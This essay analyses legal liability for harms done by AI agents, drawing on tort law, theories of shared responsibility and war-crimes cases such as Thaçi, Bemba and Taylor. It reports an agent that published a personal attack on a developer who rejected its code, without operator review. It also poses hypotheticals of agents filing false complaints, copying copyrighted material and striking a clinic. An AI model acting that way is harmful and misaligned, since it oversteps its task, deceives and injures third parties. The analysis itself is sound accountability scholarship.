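The attack was probably also within the scope of the job. Keeping a blog about the work was part of the assignment, and the attack was a blog post about a rejected submission. Yao, who discusses the incident without naming the agent, divides it into stages. Setting the task was joint planning, and the agent moved towards autonomous drift when it turned criticism into a personal attack. Publishing the post without the operator's confirmation raised the joint-planning question of why nothing had required that confirmation.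 If a human employee had answered a rejection with a tirade on the company blog, the employer would be unlikely to persuade a judge that the employee was on a frolic, and it's not clear why the agent's operator should succeed with the same argument.

Defamation is the obvious tort, but much of the post may not qualify. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation, and calling someone a hypocrite is usually an opinion. American law also requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant was at fault in regard to the statement's falsity, which normally means at least negligence if the plaintiff is a private person and more if the plaintiff is a public figure. The operator's failure to review anything before publication would be good evidence of negligence. In a California court, AB 316 would stop the operator from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously,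 so Shambaugh's 75% estimate that it had would not by itself be a defence. The operator could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

A claim based on ratification, which can make a principal liable for an agent's act it later approves, would be weaker. Leaving the agent running might look like approval, but the operator's reported instruction to act more professionally sounds more like mild disapproval.

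A victim cannot use any of these arguments to win a judgment against an operator nobody has identified. The model providers are poor substitute defendants because none of them set the task. Delay also helps the operator, because in many American states a defamation claim must be filed within a year or two, usually counted from publication rather than from the day the victim learns whom to sue.

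## Distributed responsibility: dividing the blame among all who contributed

None of the model providers set MJ Rathbun's task, but the agent could not have written its attack on Shambaugh without a model. OpenClaw's developers supplied a default personality file and invited agents to revise it, and the operator gave the agent a blog and supervised it very little. Making a model provider answer for the whole episode would be odd, but so may be saying that the providers and developers had no part in it. Theories of distributed responsibility divide responsibility for one outcome among many contributors, even if none of them was at fault or could have caused it alone.

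So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). People often respond by blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had little to do with the decision. Or they blame the whole group, which treats the official who objected like the one who pushed the plan through. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what that person contributed, knew and was free to do. He rejected the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing.

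Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. The code had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards used in earlier models, tested the software poorly and reacted slowly to reports of injuries. Nissenbaum argued that responsibility is also hidden when people treat bugs as inevitable or blame the computer, and when companies claim to own their software but refuse liability for it. California's AB 316 is a late attempt to stop people from blaming the computer. It bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

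### Responsibility without fault

Thompson and Nissenbaum expected a careful inquiry to find people who had done something wrong. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) focuses on harm for which such an inquiry would find nobody at fault. It describes networks of people, companies and programs whose separate acts are morally neutral but together do serious harm. Floridi would trace the harm back to the network that produced it and, by default, hold every participant who made a causal difference fully responsible, whatever that participant intended. A participant could still give reasons to be excused.

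Floridi based this approach partly on strict liability and partly on backpropagation, the usual way of training a neural network, which sends an error at the output back through the network and adjusts each connection that contributed to it. Similarly, Floridi cares less about punishing the participants than about getting them to change how their own network behaves. If they all know the rule, and know that the others know it, they have a reason to watch one another and fix problems early.

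However, a very large number of people can make a causal difference to a harm. Shambaugh made one to the attack on him, because the agent would have had nothing to complain about if he had accepted its code. He would presumably soon be excused from Floridi's default, but then the outcome depends mostly on the reasons for excusing people, which look a lot like the ordinary questions about fault. The proposal also needs participants who know that they are in a network together. A marketplace, a rental firm and a model provider might manage this, but they cannot watch a client who pays through a broker to stay unknown.

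### One third each, or one each

Floridi's default is all or nothing. Two computer scientists, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, worked out a measure that comes in degrees in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). If someone's act was a cause of an outcome, their degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. Anyone whose act was not a cause gets zero.

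In one of their examples, a candidate wins an election 11 to 0. No single vote made the difference. If five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is one sixth. If the result had been 6 to 5, each of the six who voted for the winner would have a degree of 1.

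Suppose that in the broker case the agent starts three subagents, each of which files a false safety complaint, and that any one complaint would have been enough for the marketplace to take down the shop. The outcome would depend on a given complaint only if the other two were withdrawn, so k is 2 and each subagent has a degree of responsibility of one third. If three officials must all approve a drone strike, however, any one of them could have prevented it by refusing, without any other change. In that case k is 0 and each official has a degree of 1.

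The three officials' degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed total, and a court could not use them directly to divide damages.

An operator can't lower its own degree of responsibility by adding spare subagents. With a hundred subagents, each would have a degree of only one hundredth, but the client and the firm would each still have a degree of 1, because none of the subagents would have filed anything if the client had not made the request or if the firm had not run the agent. A flaw in the subagents' shared model would also have a degree of 1 if correcting it would have stopped them all. Someone who lists only the subagents as possible causes will miss all three, so the assignment of responsibility depends heavily on who draws up the list.

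Redundancy lowers each intermediary's degree of responsibility. If the client had sent the same request to three brokers, any one of whom would have got the shop removed, each broker's degree would be one third. Each could truthfully say that the harm would have happened without them. That may be one attraction of spreading an order over several intermediaries, and it is a good reason to keep Thompson's refusal to accept "it would have happened anyway" as an excuse.

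Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility because a person can cause something unknowingly. They define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they believed when they acted. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The person who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of one tenth. If the broker thought there was a one-in-five chance that the firm's agent would lie to get the shop removed, and the broker's order was necessary for that to happen, the broker's degree of blame is 0.2. Neither measure depends on whether a client hopes for lies or would be appalled by them.

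### Drawing the chain and finding the fault

Using such a measure requires knowing who and what was in the chain. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a diagram for this, the Operational Agency Graph. In their example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot starts several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user's request was lawful and general, so it is poor evidence that the user knew about the copying, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool.

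The graph shows people, companies and AI systems in a single map of causes. For each AI system, the court would treat how it pursued its goal as a stand-in for intent, and how it predicted consequences as a stand-in for foresight. The court would judge the system's safeguards as it would judge a person's care. Mukherjee and Chang would use these findings to divide culpability among the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. The AI would get no legal personality and no share of the blame. They mention a Roman precedent, in which masters answered for the business dealings of slaves, who had no legal personality. A master was liable in full for a deal he had ordered, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund the slave managed.

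The safeguards seem the most useful of these three kinds of evidence, because some person or company chose them and there may be records of the choice. Goal-directedness is weaker evidence, because an agent's tendency to lie to reach its goal could come from the developer's training, the operator's instructions or the agent's own notes, and a court would still need to know who intended what. In an opaque chain, the graph will have at least one point that nobody can identify, but it could still show investigators where the instruction entered and therefore whose logs to request.

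Several research groups have tested whether AI models can find the faulty agent in a log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people had marked the agent to blame and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers gave models the whole log at once, gave it to them one step at a time, or had them repeatedly halve it to narrow down the error. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

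*Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) soon improved on this with a method in which the model explains a suspected error, proposes a correction and predicts what would have happened next. It found the right step in about 47% of the logs from automatically generated systems, compared with about 17% for the earlier approach, and in about 29% of the logs from hand-built systems. The models in these experiments are more than a year old, and today's would probably do better.

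Better models would not fix a problem with the definition, though. Under it, none of the three redundant subagents in the broker case made a decisive error, because correcting any one of them would still have left the shop offline. The agents in these experiments also failed at their tasks, while the broker's agent succeeded in taking the shop down, as the client wanted. A tool that looks for the step where a job went wrong might therefore find no error.

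### Who bears the missing client's share

Courts had to divide liability long before anyone could calculate degrees of it. When several people's wrongs combine to cause one harm that can't be divided, the traditional common-law rule is joint and several liability. The victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares.

Suppose the competitor in the broker case lost $300,000, and a court held all three parties liable, assigning 60% of the fault to the client, 10% to the broker and 30% to the rental firm. Under joint and several liability, the firm could have to pay the whole $300,000. It could seek $30,000 from the broker, but it could recover the client's $180,000 only if someone found the client. Many American states have restricted this rule since the 1980s, and some defendants now pay only their own percentage, which is called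 several liability. The firm would then pay $90,000 and the broker $30,000, leaving the competitor with the remaining $180,000 loss.

The choice of rule therefore decides who bears the hidden client's share of the loss. Several liability seems fairer to the firm, but it gives the firm a reason to blame the absent client for nearly everything, and the client will not be in court to disagree. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment (2000) has a sensible exception. Someone who is liable for failing to protect the victim against the specific risk of an intentional wrong must also pay the share of the person who committed it. If the firm had a duty to guard against clients who use its agents for fraud, it could not leave the competitor to bear the client's share merely because the client had disappeared. But it is far from certain that the firm owes strangers such a duty, and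 the firm would dispute it.

The victim has a harder case when any of several defendants could have caused the harm and no one can tell which one did. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove the shot was not his.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) took the idea much further. Judith Sindell attributed her cancer to DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she couldn't show whose pills her mother had taken. The same court held, by four votes to three, that she could sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Under this rule, called market-share liability, each company would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could prove that it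 hadn't made the pills her mother took. A company with a fifth of the market would pay a fifth of the damages in every such case, so over many lawsuits it would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

This rule could apply to agents that nobody can trace only under strict conditions. All the DES makers had sold essentially the same drug and, according to Sindell, had all wrongly exposed women to it. In contrast, one agent from one firm harmed the competitor. The other rental firms did nothing to it, and their market share is no evidence that they did. The rule would make more sense for a mass fraud in which thousands of people get deceptive messages from agents at several hosting companies that all run the same free model and keep no logs. Each host could pay in proportion to its traffic if a court first decided that running agents this way was itself negligent. American courts have mostly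 refused to extend *Sindell* beyond DES.

### Guilt through a common plan

Criminal courts can't assign guilt by percentage. A prosecutor who knows that a group committed a murder, but not which member did it, normally has no case against any of them. The Yugoslavia tribunal faced this problem in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had gone into the village of Jaskići with an armed group in June 1992. Five men were dead when the group left. The trial judges acquitted Tadić of these murders because they found no evidence that he had taken part.

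The appeals judges convicted him in 1999, in a judgment also known for its treatment of state control over armed groups. They relied on a doctrine now called joint criminal enterprise (JCE), which makes each participant in a common criminal plan liable for the crimes committed under it. The judges drew it largely from trials after the Second World War. In one, a German captain in Essen had loudly ordered a soldier not to interfere if a crowd attacked three captured British airmen. The crowd killed the airmen, and the court convicted the captain along with others.

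Joint criminal enterprise (JCE) requires several people, a common plan that involves a crime, and a contribution by the accused. In its basic form, all the participants intend the crime. The systemic form applies to places such as concentration camps. The extended form covers a crime outside the plan if it was a foreseeable consequence and the accused willingly took that risk. The judges convicted Tadić of the murders under the extended form. The plan was to drive non-Serbs out of the region, and the judges thought it foreseeable that someone would be killed.

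Two features make the doctrine useful when the chain of command is hidden. The participants don't need to belong to any military, political or administrative structure, and judges can infer the plan from how people act together. In *Brđanin* (2007), the tribunal's appeals judges accepted that the person who physically commits the crime can be outside the enterprise, as long as one of its members uses that person to carry out the plan. An AI agent would therefore not have to be a participant or have a guilty mind, because the guilt lies with the people who used it. This avoids much of Spadaro's objection to treating machines as subordinates.

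JCE requires a shared criminal purpose. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2003 that a participant must share the purpose, not merely know about it. A model provider therefore does not join an armed group's enterprise just by learning that the group is using its models, though it might risk liability for aiding a crime if it keeps supplying them. In the clinic case, the office and the local commander shared the purpose of destroying enemy supply points, which is lawful in war. Because they had no criminal plan, even the extended form of JCE does not apply. If the office had instead set out to empty the district by bombing its clinics, and the local commander had joined in, both could be guilty, even though one knew the other only by a call sign.

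### The Thaçi judgment

In September 2026 judges used JCE to convict Hashim Thaçi, a former president of Kosovo who had argued that he had no real command over the killers. Thaçi had been a leader of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), a guerrilla force that fought Serbian rule in 1998 and 1999. He resigned as president in November 2020 to face charges at the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a court in The Hague with international judges that tries former KLA members. His co-defendants were Kadri Veseli and Jakup Krasniqi, both former speakers of parliament, and Rexhep Selimi, a former member of parliament.

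The charges against Hashim Thaçi and his co-defendants covered crimes in Kosovo and northern Albania from at least March 1998 to September 1999, according to the Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi et al*. Prosecutors alleged 102 murders and relied on both joint criminal enterprise (JCE) and command responsibility. The trial ran from April 2023 to February 2026. Prishtina Insight's *Delay to Thaci War Crimes Verdict Draws Criticism in Kosovo* (2026) reports that by its close the judges had received evidence from about 270 witnesses and admitted 5,497 exhibits, and that the transcript came to 29,238 pages.

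The defence argued that the KLA had no proper army command structure, so its leaders lacked real authority over the fighters who committed crimes. It also described Thaçi's contributions to the war as political or neutral. Prosecutor Matt Halling replied that Thaçi had directly supported the enterprise's purpose, citing how he talked about a rival party, the Democratic League of Kosovo, according to Prishtina Insight's *Hague Prosecution Insists KLA Leaders on Trial Directly Supported Crimes*.

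On 16 September the judges found all four men guilty of war crimes. The Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026) reports 385 victims of arbitrary detention, 303 of torture, 49 of cruel treatment and 96 of murder. Thaçi and Krasniqi each got 25 years, Veseli 18 and Selimi 13. The judges acquitted them of crimes against humanity because the prosecution had not proved a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. They also acquitted them of some individual incidents.

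The convictions turned on a common criminal purpose of targeting people whom the KLA's leaders saw as opponents, including Kosovo Albanians from rival groups, alleged collaborators with the Serbian authorities, and some Roma and Serbs. All four had contributed to it significantly, but in different ways:

| Defendant | Main positions | What the judges found | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thaçi | General Staff; head of the Political Directorate | Helped to form and carry out the policy; took part in arrests and in one murder; gave false assurances that the KLA obeyed the law | 25 years |
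| Krasniqi | General Staff; spokesman; deputy commander | Helped to form the policy; encouraged crimes through communiqués, speeches and orders | 25 years |
| Veseli | Head of the Intelligence Directorate | Identified opponents, many of whom were later murdered, on little more than rumour | 18 years |
| Selimi | Head of the Operational Directorate; inspector general | Took part in arrests; tolerated serious violations | 13 years |

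These findings mainly make the argument about command structure less important. A guerrilla force may have loose control over its fighters at the front and still organise the arrest of its opponents. The judges found that Thaçi had helped set up a structure, competent bodies and regulations for targeting alleged collaborators. Krasniqi's communiqués claimed responsibility for assassinations, and one warned collaborators that "we will kill them if they continue to follow the wrong path". A leader who helps choose the victims and publicly approves of the killings has contributed to the plan, even if a particular unit would not have obeyed him.

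Before the verdict, the lawyer Mark Ellis pointed out in Euronews Albania's *Two narratives, one verdict* that neither JCE nor command responsibility necessarily requires a typical military hierarchy. But command responsibility does require effective control, so the defence's argument threatened it more. International tribunals also don't normally convict someone on both grounds for the same crime. If both apply, they convict the person as a participant and may impose a longer sentence if the person held a senior position. Because the four men were found guilty as participants, command responsibility could add little for the same crimes.

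Selimi's case is the closest to a commander's failure. The judges thought his official position gave him less authority over other KLA members than his co-defendants had, but they blamed him for failing to ensure that the force obeyed humanitarian law and for his part in detaining 13 parliamentarians. A JCE conviction can rest partly on such failures.

The International Criminal Court took a similar approach when it convicted Ali Kushayb, a leader of the Janjaweed militia in Darfur, in October 2025 under a related doctrine called co-perpetration. Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur* explains that the judges found the militia's command structure fluid and overlapping, and his authority real but not absolute. They based his guilt partly on shared participation and partly on specific orders. The article objects that a state-backed system of violence came to look like the decisions of individual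 commanders. Survivors of the clinic strike could make the same objection if a court convicted the local commander but never reached the office abroad.

The Kosovo case offers limited guidance on hidden principals because the defendants were public figures who had issued statements about what they were doing. Even so, the evidence was hard to get. The judges described a persistent climate of witness intimidation, in which several prosecution witnesses withdrew or changed their earlier statements. *Another sentence for Kosovo former president* (Capacci, 2026) reports that on 17 November the court found Thaçi guilty of attempts to obstruct justice and sentenced him to a further 17 months. Evidence from an AI agent's log avoids the problem of witness intimidation, but a principal with access to the log can delete it.

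### Whether JCE makes people guilty by association

All four defendants had argued in an earlier appeal to the Kosovo Specialist Chambers that the court's founding law, which doesn't mention JCE, could not be read to include it. Wolfgang Schomburg, a former judge of the Yugoslavia tribunal, makes this objection, which is as old as the doctrine, at length in *Jurisprudence on JCE*. He calls the doctrine unnecessary and even dangerous, because judges invented it and it may punish people for something that was not a crime in law when they did it. An article on Völkerrechtsblog similarly argues that courts have stretched JCE and command responsibility to cover collective violence, and that this has somewhat weakened legality and certainty.

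The Thaçi verdict has revived the complaint. In *Flawed, but Forward*, Trampe and Stephan (2026) call the verdict a major moment for accountability in Kosovo, but they criticise its "expansive interpretation" of JCE and say questions about the legality of the convictions remain unresolved. Others object to what the theory implies about the rest of the KLA. QKSS, a Kosovar security think tank, asks in its *KSC Discussion Paper* whether the court had in effect put the whole organisation on trial. In *What now for liberation movements?*, Bekaj argues that the case is an attempt to find a guilty party in an alleged enterprise because the court can't or won't investigate individual crimes.

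That last criticism is hard to reconcile with the findings. The judges attributed particular acts to each man and gave the men different sentences. They acquitted all four of some incidents, and the presiding judge said that the trial was not about the legitimacy of the KLA or its goal of independence. Judges have also rejected JCE charges against prominent KLA men, which shows that membership was not enough for a conviction. Dunya News' *UN tribunal acquits Kosovo ex-PM of war crimes* reports that the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Ramush Haradinaj, a former prime minister, and two aides after a retrial, finding that they had not taken part in such an enterprise.

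The critics have a stronger case against the extended form of JCE, because it allows a murder conviction for someone who foresaw the killing but did not intend it. In 2010, judges at the Cambodian tribunal refused to apply it to the Khmer Rouge's crimes because they found too little support for it in the law of the 1970s. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule in English law. It held that foreseeing a companion's crime is only evidence of intending to assist it.

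This matters a great deal for AI agents, whose misconduct is often foreseeable in a general way. Under a broad version of the extended form, a group that used agents for a minor crime could be guilty of almost anything the agents did along the way. The basic form, which requires that the participants intend the crime, gives much better protection against guilt by association. It would also let off many people who were merely careless, and prosecutors would need an offence of carelessness to convict them.

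The Thaçi convictions are not final. The day after the verdict, Idrizi reported in *What Comes Next After the Conviction Of Kosovo's Former President?* that the four men were preparing to appeal and that prosecutors would review the acquittals.

### Whether sharing blame weakens each person's duty

People may also take less care when they share responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested a related effect in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the fit ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it too. A rental firm that knows the marketplace also screens complaints and the model provider also watches for abuse could well become less careful with its own checks.

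The law gives people less incentive to dilute their blame by involving others than the word "shared" suggests. Under joint and several liability, each defendant may have to pay all the damages, so a firm with an untraceable client has more to fear than one that shares liability with a rich and visible customer. Prison terms also do not get shorter as the number of defendants grows. The four KLA leaders received 81 years in total, and a fifth defendant would not have reduced any of their sentences. The incentive is strongest under several liability, because each additional contributor can reduce what the others pay.

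The same point applies to the moral responsibility of the three officials who must all approve a drone strike. Each has a degree of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure, so none can claim to be only a third responsible. They may still behave as if they were. An official who sees two other signatures is likely to read the file less carefully, much as the students waited for someone else to get up.

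Nobody had told Darley and Latané's students whose job it was to get help. An organisation can avoid that by giving each person a different thing to check. One official could check the list of medical sites, another the age of the images, and a third whether anyone can recall the drone. No official could then treat a colleague's signature as evidence that their own check had been done. This is harder to arrange across a chain of strangers, where the broker has never spoken to the firm's engineers and does not know what they check.

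## Whether a distant principal was in control: remote and concealed superiors in court

A client who pays a broker, or an officer who sends instructions over an encrypted link, can argue that someone closer to the harm was in charge. Political leaders and generals have used this defence in court for decades. The doctrine determines what a court must find to reject it. Respondeat superior and command responsibility require some form of control over whoever caused the harm, while joint criminal enterprise requires a contribution to the plan, which a distant leader often makes by sending orders, money or weapons.

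### Bemba's conviction and acquittal

The ICC's first ruling on command responsibility concerned a leader whose troops were in another country. Jean-Pierre Bemba headed the Movement for the Liberation of Congo (MLC), a political party with its own army in the north-west of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In October 2002 he sent soldiers into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, put down a rebellion. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians.

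On 21 March 2016 the trial judges convicted Bemba as a military commander, and later sentenced him to 18 years. They found that he controlled the MLC's money, could open inquiries and set up courts-martial, and had given the order to withdraw. His lawyers objected that no document recorded any operational order from him. But one witness had heard him instruct commanders by radio and heard some of them complain that he wasn't using code. Another had heard him order a colonel in the field to execute certain people.

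The appeals judges overturned Bemba's conviction by three votes to two on 8 June 2018. They removed the criminal acts that prosecutors had added too late. According to the International Criminal Court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), that left one murder, the rapes of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. The majority acquitted him of these because the trial judges had seriously erred in finding that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

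Bemba had set up an inquiry, a court-martial and two fact-finding missions, given a speech to his troops, and written to a United Nations representative and to the head of a human rights organisation. The trial judges considered these measures grossly inadequate. In *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), a majority of the International Criminal Court's appeal judges found that the trial court had paid too little attention to the difficulties he faced "as a remote commander". His investigators were working in a foreign country, and one witness's evidence suggested that they needed local officials to guide them and put them in touch with people.

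The majority also objected that the trial judges had set a list of things a commander might have done beside a list of crimes, which doesn't show that he acted unreasonably. It said a court must specify measures that were available to him at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander in his position would have taken. The trial judges had faulted Bemba for not moving his troops away from civilians, but the charges had never mentioned this. He said that if he had known of the allegation, he would have argued that moving the troops was unfeasible or would have exposed soldiers to friendly fire.

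The court also could not blame him for an inquiry's poor results merely because he had started it. It would have to show that the inquiry had serious flaws, that he knew of them, and that he had the authority and practical means to correct them.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* argues that Bemba's conviction should have been upheld. The two judges pointed out that Bemba had sent two missions into the Central African Republic at the height of the operation, so he evidently could investigate there. The witness the majority relied on had described inquiries with members from both countries, and the dissenters took this to show how Bemba could overcome the difficulty of investigating abroad. They also accused the majority of overturning findings because it doubted them, without examining the evidence behind them.

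The dissenters are more persuasive about Bemba's own powers, since the majority itself accepted that distance had not prevented him from investigating. The majority has the stronger position on what a prosecutor has to specify, because "he should have done more" is hard for any defendant to answer, and a court that names the missing measure can check whether it was possible.

### How far distance excuses a superior

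The majority had concerns about the findings on Bemba's control and knowledge but decided neither question, so the acquittal does not establish that he lacked effective control. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* accepts that distance can affect what a commander knows, controls and can do. It argues that the Rome Statute sets no separate standard for remote commanders, and that modern communications may make distance almost irrelevant. Judge Chile Eboe-Osuji, who voted to acquit, wrote in a separate opinion that geographic remoteness was "only a factor to be considered among other circumstances".

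Two other judges in the majority, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, went further in protecting people at the top. They argued in *Separate opinion* that nobody can effectively control thousands of soldiers individually. In their view, a senior commander's main duty is to ensure that the officers directly below them can control their own units, and to replace or support those who can't. A general who answers for a private's crime is therefore at fault for neglecting the private's superiors.

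This is a sensible account of an army, but it could let a principal narrow his own duties by adding layers. The client in the broker case might say that his only duty was to choose a competent broker. The account also works badly if the layers are AI agents, which have no legal duties. The nearest human should therefore have to supervise the whole arrangement, however many agents it contains.

### Whether the superior's failure caused the crimes

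Bemba's trial judges thought it unnecessary to show that the crimes would not have happened if he had exercised proper control, although they believed they had shown it. The appeals majority acquitted him without settling what Article 28 requires on this point. In *New court, same division*, O'Sullivan cites the five appeals judges' conflicting opinions as evidence that the doctrine is far from settled.

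Monageng and Hofmański would require a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crimes, or at least changed how they happened. They rejected a strict "but for" test because one can always imagine some unlikely event that would have led to the crimes anyway. In their view, a commander who fails to punish past crimes is liable only for later crimes that result from that failure.

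Van den Wyngaert and Morrison would not require causation. They thought that requiring it would leave the duty to punish with almost no use. They also argued that a superior who does nothing leaves the risk of crime unchanged, and that failing to reduce a risk is not causing the harm. According to O'Sullivan, Eboe-Osuji seemed to favour an intermediate test, under which the failure must have made a more than negligible contribution.

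The argument about leaving a risk unchanged is weaker when the superior created the risk. Bemba's troops would not have been in the Central African Republic if he had not sent them, and an AI agent does nothing until someone starts it.

Causation may sometimes be easier to prove for an agent than for soldiers. Nobody can repeat a military campaign with better training to see whether the soldiers behave differently. But if investigators have the same version of the model, its instructions and the data it received, they can run the agent again with the missing safeguard added. Suppose the agent attacks a clinic in most of 100 runs without a list of medical sites, but in only two of 100 with the list. That would be good evidence of a high probability that the list would have prevented the attack. The method fails if the operator has deleted the instructions or the provider has withdrawn the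 model.

### Convicting the supplier instead of the commander

Prosecutors who cannot prove control can still charge a distant leader with aiding the crimes. The best-known example is Charles Taylor, president of Liberia from 1997 to 2003. Rebels of the Revolutionary United Front and their allies killed, raped and mutilated civilians in neighbouring Sierra Leone during its civil war. Taylor was not their formal commander and denied supporting them.

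In April 2012, judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone found that Taylor had substantial influence over the rebel leaders but not effective command and control. They therefore did not hold him liable as a superior, and also rejected the charge of joint criminal enterprise. They convicted him of aiding and abetting the rebels' crimes through arms, ammunition, personnel and other support, and of planning attacks with the rebel commander Sam Bockarie, including the campaign that reached the capital, Freetown, in January 1999. Appeals judges upheld his 50-year sentence in September 2013.

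Taylor's distance from the fighting therefore did little to help him. His influence over the rebels was too weak to establish command responsibility, but it was still relevant to other forms of liability, and his part in the planning tied him to particular attacks. These other forms of liability depend on what the accused contributed, so prosecutors didn't have to show that Taylor could have stopped the rebels.

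The Yugoslavia tribunal had briefly made this much harder. Momčilo Perišić was chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav Army from 1993 to 1998. His army sent weapons and officers to Serb forces in Bosnia and Croatia, and kept paying many of those officers. In 2011 trial judges sentenced him to 27 years, mainly for aiding and abetting crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica. They also convicted him as a superior for not punishing officers who shelled Zagreb.

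The appeals judges acquitted Perišić in February 2013. They held that aid must be "specifically directed" at the crimes, and that a court needs explicit evidence of this when the helper is far away. Supplying an army at war was not enough, even though that army also committed atrocities. They also found that he lacked effective control over the officers who shelled Zagreb. There was evidence that the Serb commander there had ignored his instruction not to attack the city.

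Less than a year later, in *Šainović* (January 2014), a differently composed appeals bench of the same tribunal rejected specific direction, though Perišić's acquittal stood. The bench held that helpers are liable if their aid has a substantial effect on the crime and they know that it assists the crime. Taylor's appeals judges had reached the same conclusion in 2013. In December 2015 the Yugoslavia tribunal followed *Šainović* when it ordered a retrial of Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, two senior officials of Serbia's secret police. Judges convicted both men in 2021.

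A specific direction requirement would help anyone who hides behind an AI agent avoid liability. A sponsor who supplies a drone and a paid model account can point to lawful uses for both, and is unlikely to put an unlawful use in writing. But the requirement also protects companies that sell general-purpose tools to customers they don't control. Without it, the distinction between an innocent supplier and an accomplice depends mostly on what the supplier knew. The ICC has a further safeguard, because the Rome Statute requires an ordinary aider to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

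### States behind armed groups

When a state fights through a proxy group, a court may have to decide whether the group's acts count as the state's own. The court is not deciding any individual's guilt, and "effective control" here means control over an operation.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, set the test in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained, equipped and supplied the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped choose their targets. The court held that even this involvement did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of humanitarian law. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred. The court did hold the United States responsible for the acts of its own officials and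 agents, including laying mines in Nicaraguan waters and giving the rebels unlawful support.

In *Tadić* (1999), the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals judges found this too strict for organised armed groups and required only overall control. A state has overall control if it finances, trains or equips a group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It doesn't need to order each operation. The judges distinguished organised groups because they have a hierarchy through which a state can exert control. They kept a stricter rule for private individuals and loose groups, whose acts count as the state's only if it gave specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards.

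The ICJ returned to the question in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia over genocide. Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 men and boys from Srebrenica in July 1995. The judges accepted that overall control might be a suitable test of whether a war is international, the issue in *Tadić*, but rejected it as a test of state responsibility because it would make states answer for conduct too loosely connected to them. They applied the *Nicaragua* test and found that the massacre was not attributable to Serbia.

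However, they found that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide. A state's duty depends partly on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime, and Serbia had considerable influence over the Bosnian Serbs but had not used it to prevent the genocide. Unlike Taylor, the case shows that influence over a proxy can give a sponsor a duty to intervene, even though it does not make the proxy's crime the sponsor's own act. Lawmakers could impose a similar duty on companies that have influence over harmful agents without directing them.

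The ICJ's test suits a court that wants to avoid blaming a state for a rebel group's independent decisions. But it also lets a careful sponsor finance and equip a group yet escape responsibility for its crimes by leaving the details of each operation to the people on the spot. An AI agent makes this easier because it can decide those details without a human officer who might later testify about them.

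### How prosecutors prove hidden authority

Judges can find that a superior was in control without a signed order or an organisation chart. Besides the signs of effective control that Spadaro lists, one court quoted by Case Matrix Network, which supports war crimes investigations, considered how the accused obtained the position.

Monageng and Hofmański thought that effective control requires the power to issue and enforce orders, but not that a commander must have used that power. They noted that the Special Court had applied the usual signs of control to Taylor even though he was in another country. They also accepted that receiving reports from the field is relevant to control, but not sufficient alone to establish it. A journalist, for example, may receive reports from the front without commanding anybody.

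The table translates the main kinds of evidence to AI agents.

| Evidence of control | Example from the cases | Counterpart for an AI agent | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders | Witnesses heard Bemba instruct commanders by radio | A prompt, and the power to change the standing instructions | Someone else, or the agent, may have written the text |
| Money and supplies | Bemba controlled the MLC's funding; Taylor supplied ammunition | A budget, a paid model account, rented computers | Support may give influence without command |
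| Communications | MLC officers reported to Bemba from the field | Status reports, alerts, and records of who opened them | People can receive reports without any power to respond |
| Discipline and personnel | Bemba could set up courts-martial | Power to restrict, retrain or replace the agent | Several companies may each have part of this power |
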